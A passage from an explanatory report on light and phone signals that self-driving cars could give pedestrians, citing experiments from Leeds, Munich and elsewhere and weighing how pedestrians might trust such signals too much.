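People also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a signal that is meant for them, as most passers-by in Chemnitz did with the light on the van. A pedestrian who does this loses some time, but one who acts on a signal meant for someone else may step in front of a moving car.

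#### Pointing at one person

One proposed solution is a lamp that only the person it is meant for can see, such as the interACT lamp. In principle, this is the most straightforward solution, but the Munich experiment did not test it.

Such a lamp could easily signal to one side of the street, but to signal to only one of two people standing near each other, it would need an extremely narrow beam and very precise aim. From a car 30 metres away, two people on opposite kerbs, each three metres to the side of the car's path, are about 11 degrees apart. Two people on the same kerb, one metre apart along the road, are only about 0.2 degrees apart, and even from 10 metres away they are only 1.4 degrees apart.

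The other directed design is a lit segment that follows each person. A car that has detected four people could in theory show four segments at once, and a bystander might notice that none is for her. But she has to judge where each segment points, and the segments for two people standing close together would merge. The Turin and directional-strip experiments each had only one pedestrian, so they show that people can understand a directed light, but not that it stops them from acting on a light meant for someone else.

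A message on the pedestrian's own phone would avoid the problem of angles. But the car would have to match each phone to a person it had detected, and a mistake would send a convincing message to the wrong person.

#### Signals with no addressee

A signal about the vehicle's own motion does not need to be directed at a particular person. The simplest is a brake light on the front of the car that is on only while the car is braking. What it signals is equally true for everyone who sees it and doesn't depend on the car's ability to detect people. Inventors patented similar ideas in the 1920s.

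*Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross* (Eisele and Petzoldt, 2023) reports a test of such a light using online videos. The analysis covers 48 people, who rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 10 as a car approached. One group saw a car with a magenta brake light and knew what the light meant, and the other saw the same car without it. When the car braked late from 50 km/h, average willingness to cross when it was 15 metres away was 4.7 with the light and 3.3 without. Most participants thought the light was a good idea.

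The car in the videos braked only to stop at the participant's position. In traffic, a front brake light would also come on when the car slowed for a queue, a parking space or another pedestrian. The signals in Lee's experiment also came on whenever the car braked, and the flashing headlights caused collisions. A plain brake light may be safer because it doesn't invite pedestrians to cross, as flashing headlights do. But a pedestrian could still assume that a braking car is yielding to her, as she could if it had no light at all.

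A car could also project its planned path onto the ground. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) argues for this in places where people and vehicles mix without marked crossings, because pedestrians there need to know where the car is heading as well as whether it will yield. A path that curves around a pedestrian would suggest that the car has taken her into account, but the car might have been planning to turn there anyway.

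Signals that show only the car's motion avoid confusion about which pedestrian is being addressed, because they don't indicate that the car has seen anyone. People who doubt that the car has detected them would still have to infer it from what the car does.

### How much should overtrust count against these signals?

Overtrust is relying on a signal more than its accuracy or meaning warrants. The Leeds experiments show that it can happen within an hour. Supporters of external signals have several replies.

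False detections may be rare, but rarity also encourages people to stop checking. Participants in Leeds stepped out after only 18 correct signals. By a standard calculation, 18 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 15%. A pedestrian would need to see about 3,000 correct signals to be reasonably sure that a signal fails less than once in 1,000 times, so she would have to rely on published figures rather than her own experience. More importantly, a low failure rate doesn't prevent misunderstandings. A car that detects a pedestrian and drives on because it has priority is working correctly, and it may do this many times a day.

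A better reply to that problem is that a car that has detected a pedestrian can still brake if she steps out, although the simulated car in Leeds never braked. If she had stepped out one second after the light came on, the car would have been about 25 metres away and could have stopped in about 20 metres, braking at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay. After two seconds, it would have been about 11 metres away and could not have stopped in time. A true awareness signal therefore leaves some margin for error even when misread, while a false one leaves much less because nothing prompts a car to brake for someone it has not detected.

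People may also adjust their trust in a signal after it fails. Across both groups in Leeds, 19 of 53 people were on the road in the first failure and 5 of 53 in the second. In the experiment with the queue, 13 of the 14 collisions happened in the first two blocks, and people later relied less on the headlights. This is encouraging, but people learned from simulated collisions that hurt nobody and from failures a few minutes apart. On a street, a pedestrian might see months of correct signals between failures, and she learns little from a failure that happened to somebody else.

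A missing signal may make people wait, which would offset some of the extra risk. In the brake-light study, when the car kept its speed, people who knew about the light were less willing to cross than people who did not. With the car 30 metres away at 30 km/h, average willingness was 5.6 among those who knew and 6.6 among those who did not. Eisele and Petzoldt report this difference as just significant. But judging by the degrees of freedom, their test appears to have counted each person's two ratings of a video as coming from two different people. With a correct count, the difference would very probably not be significant.

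Other studies have found similar effects. In an earlier study by Petzoldt and colleagues, people took longer to recognise that a car without a front brake light was braking if other cars had one. The 54-paper review also describes a virtual-reality study by Mahadevan and colleagues in which participants were more cautious with vehicles that had no interface. It is therefore plausible that a missing signal makes people more cautious, which could help a pedestrian whom a car has failed to detect. However, this caution also delays pedestrians when an ordinary car without a lamp stops for them, and it does not protect them when a lamp lights up by mistake or for the person beside them.
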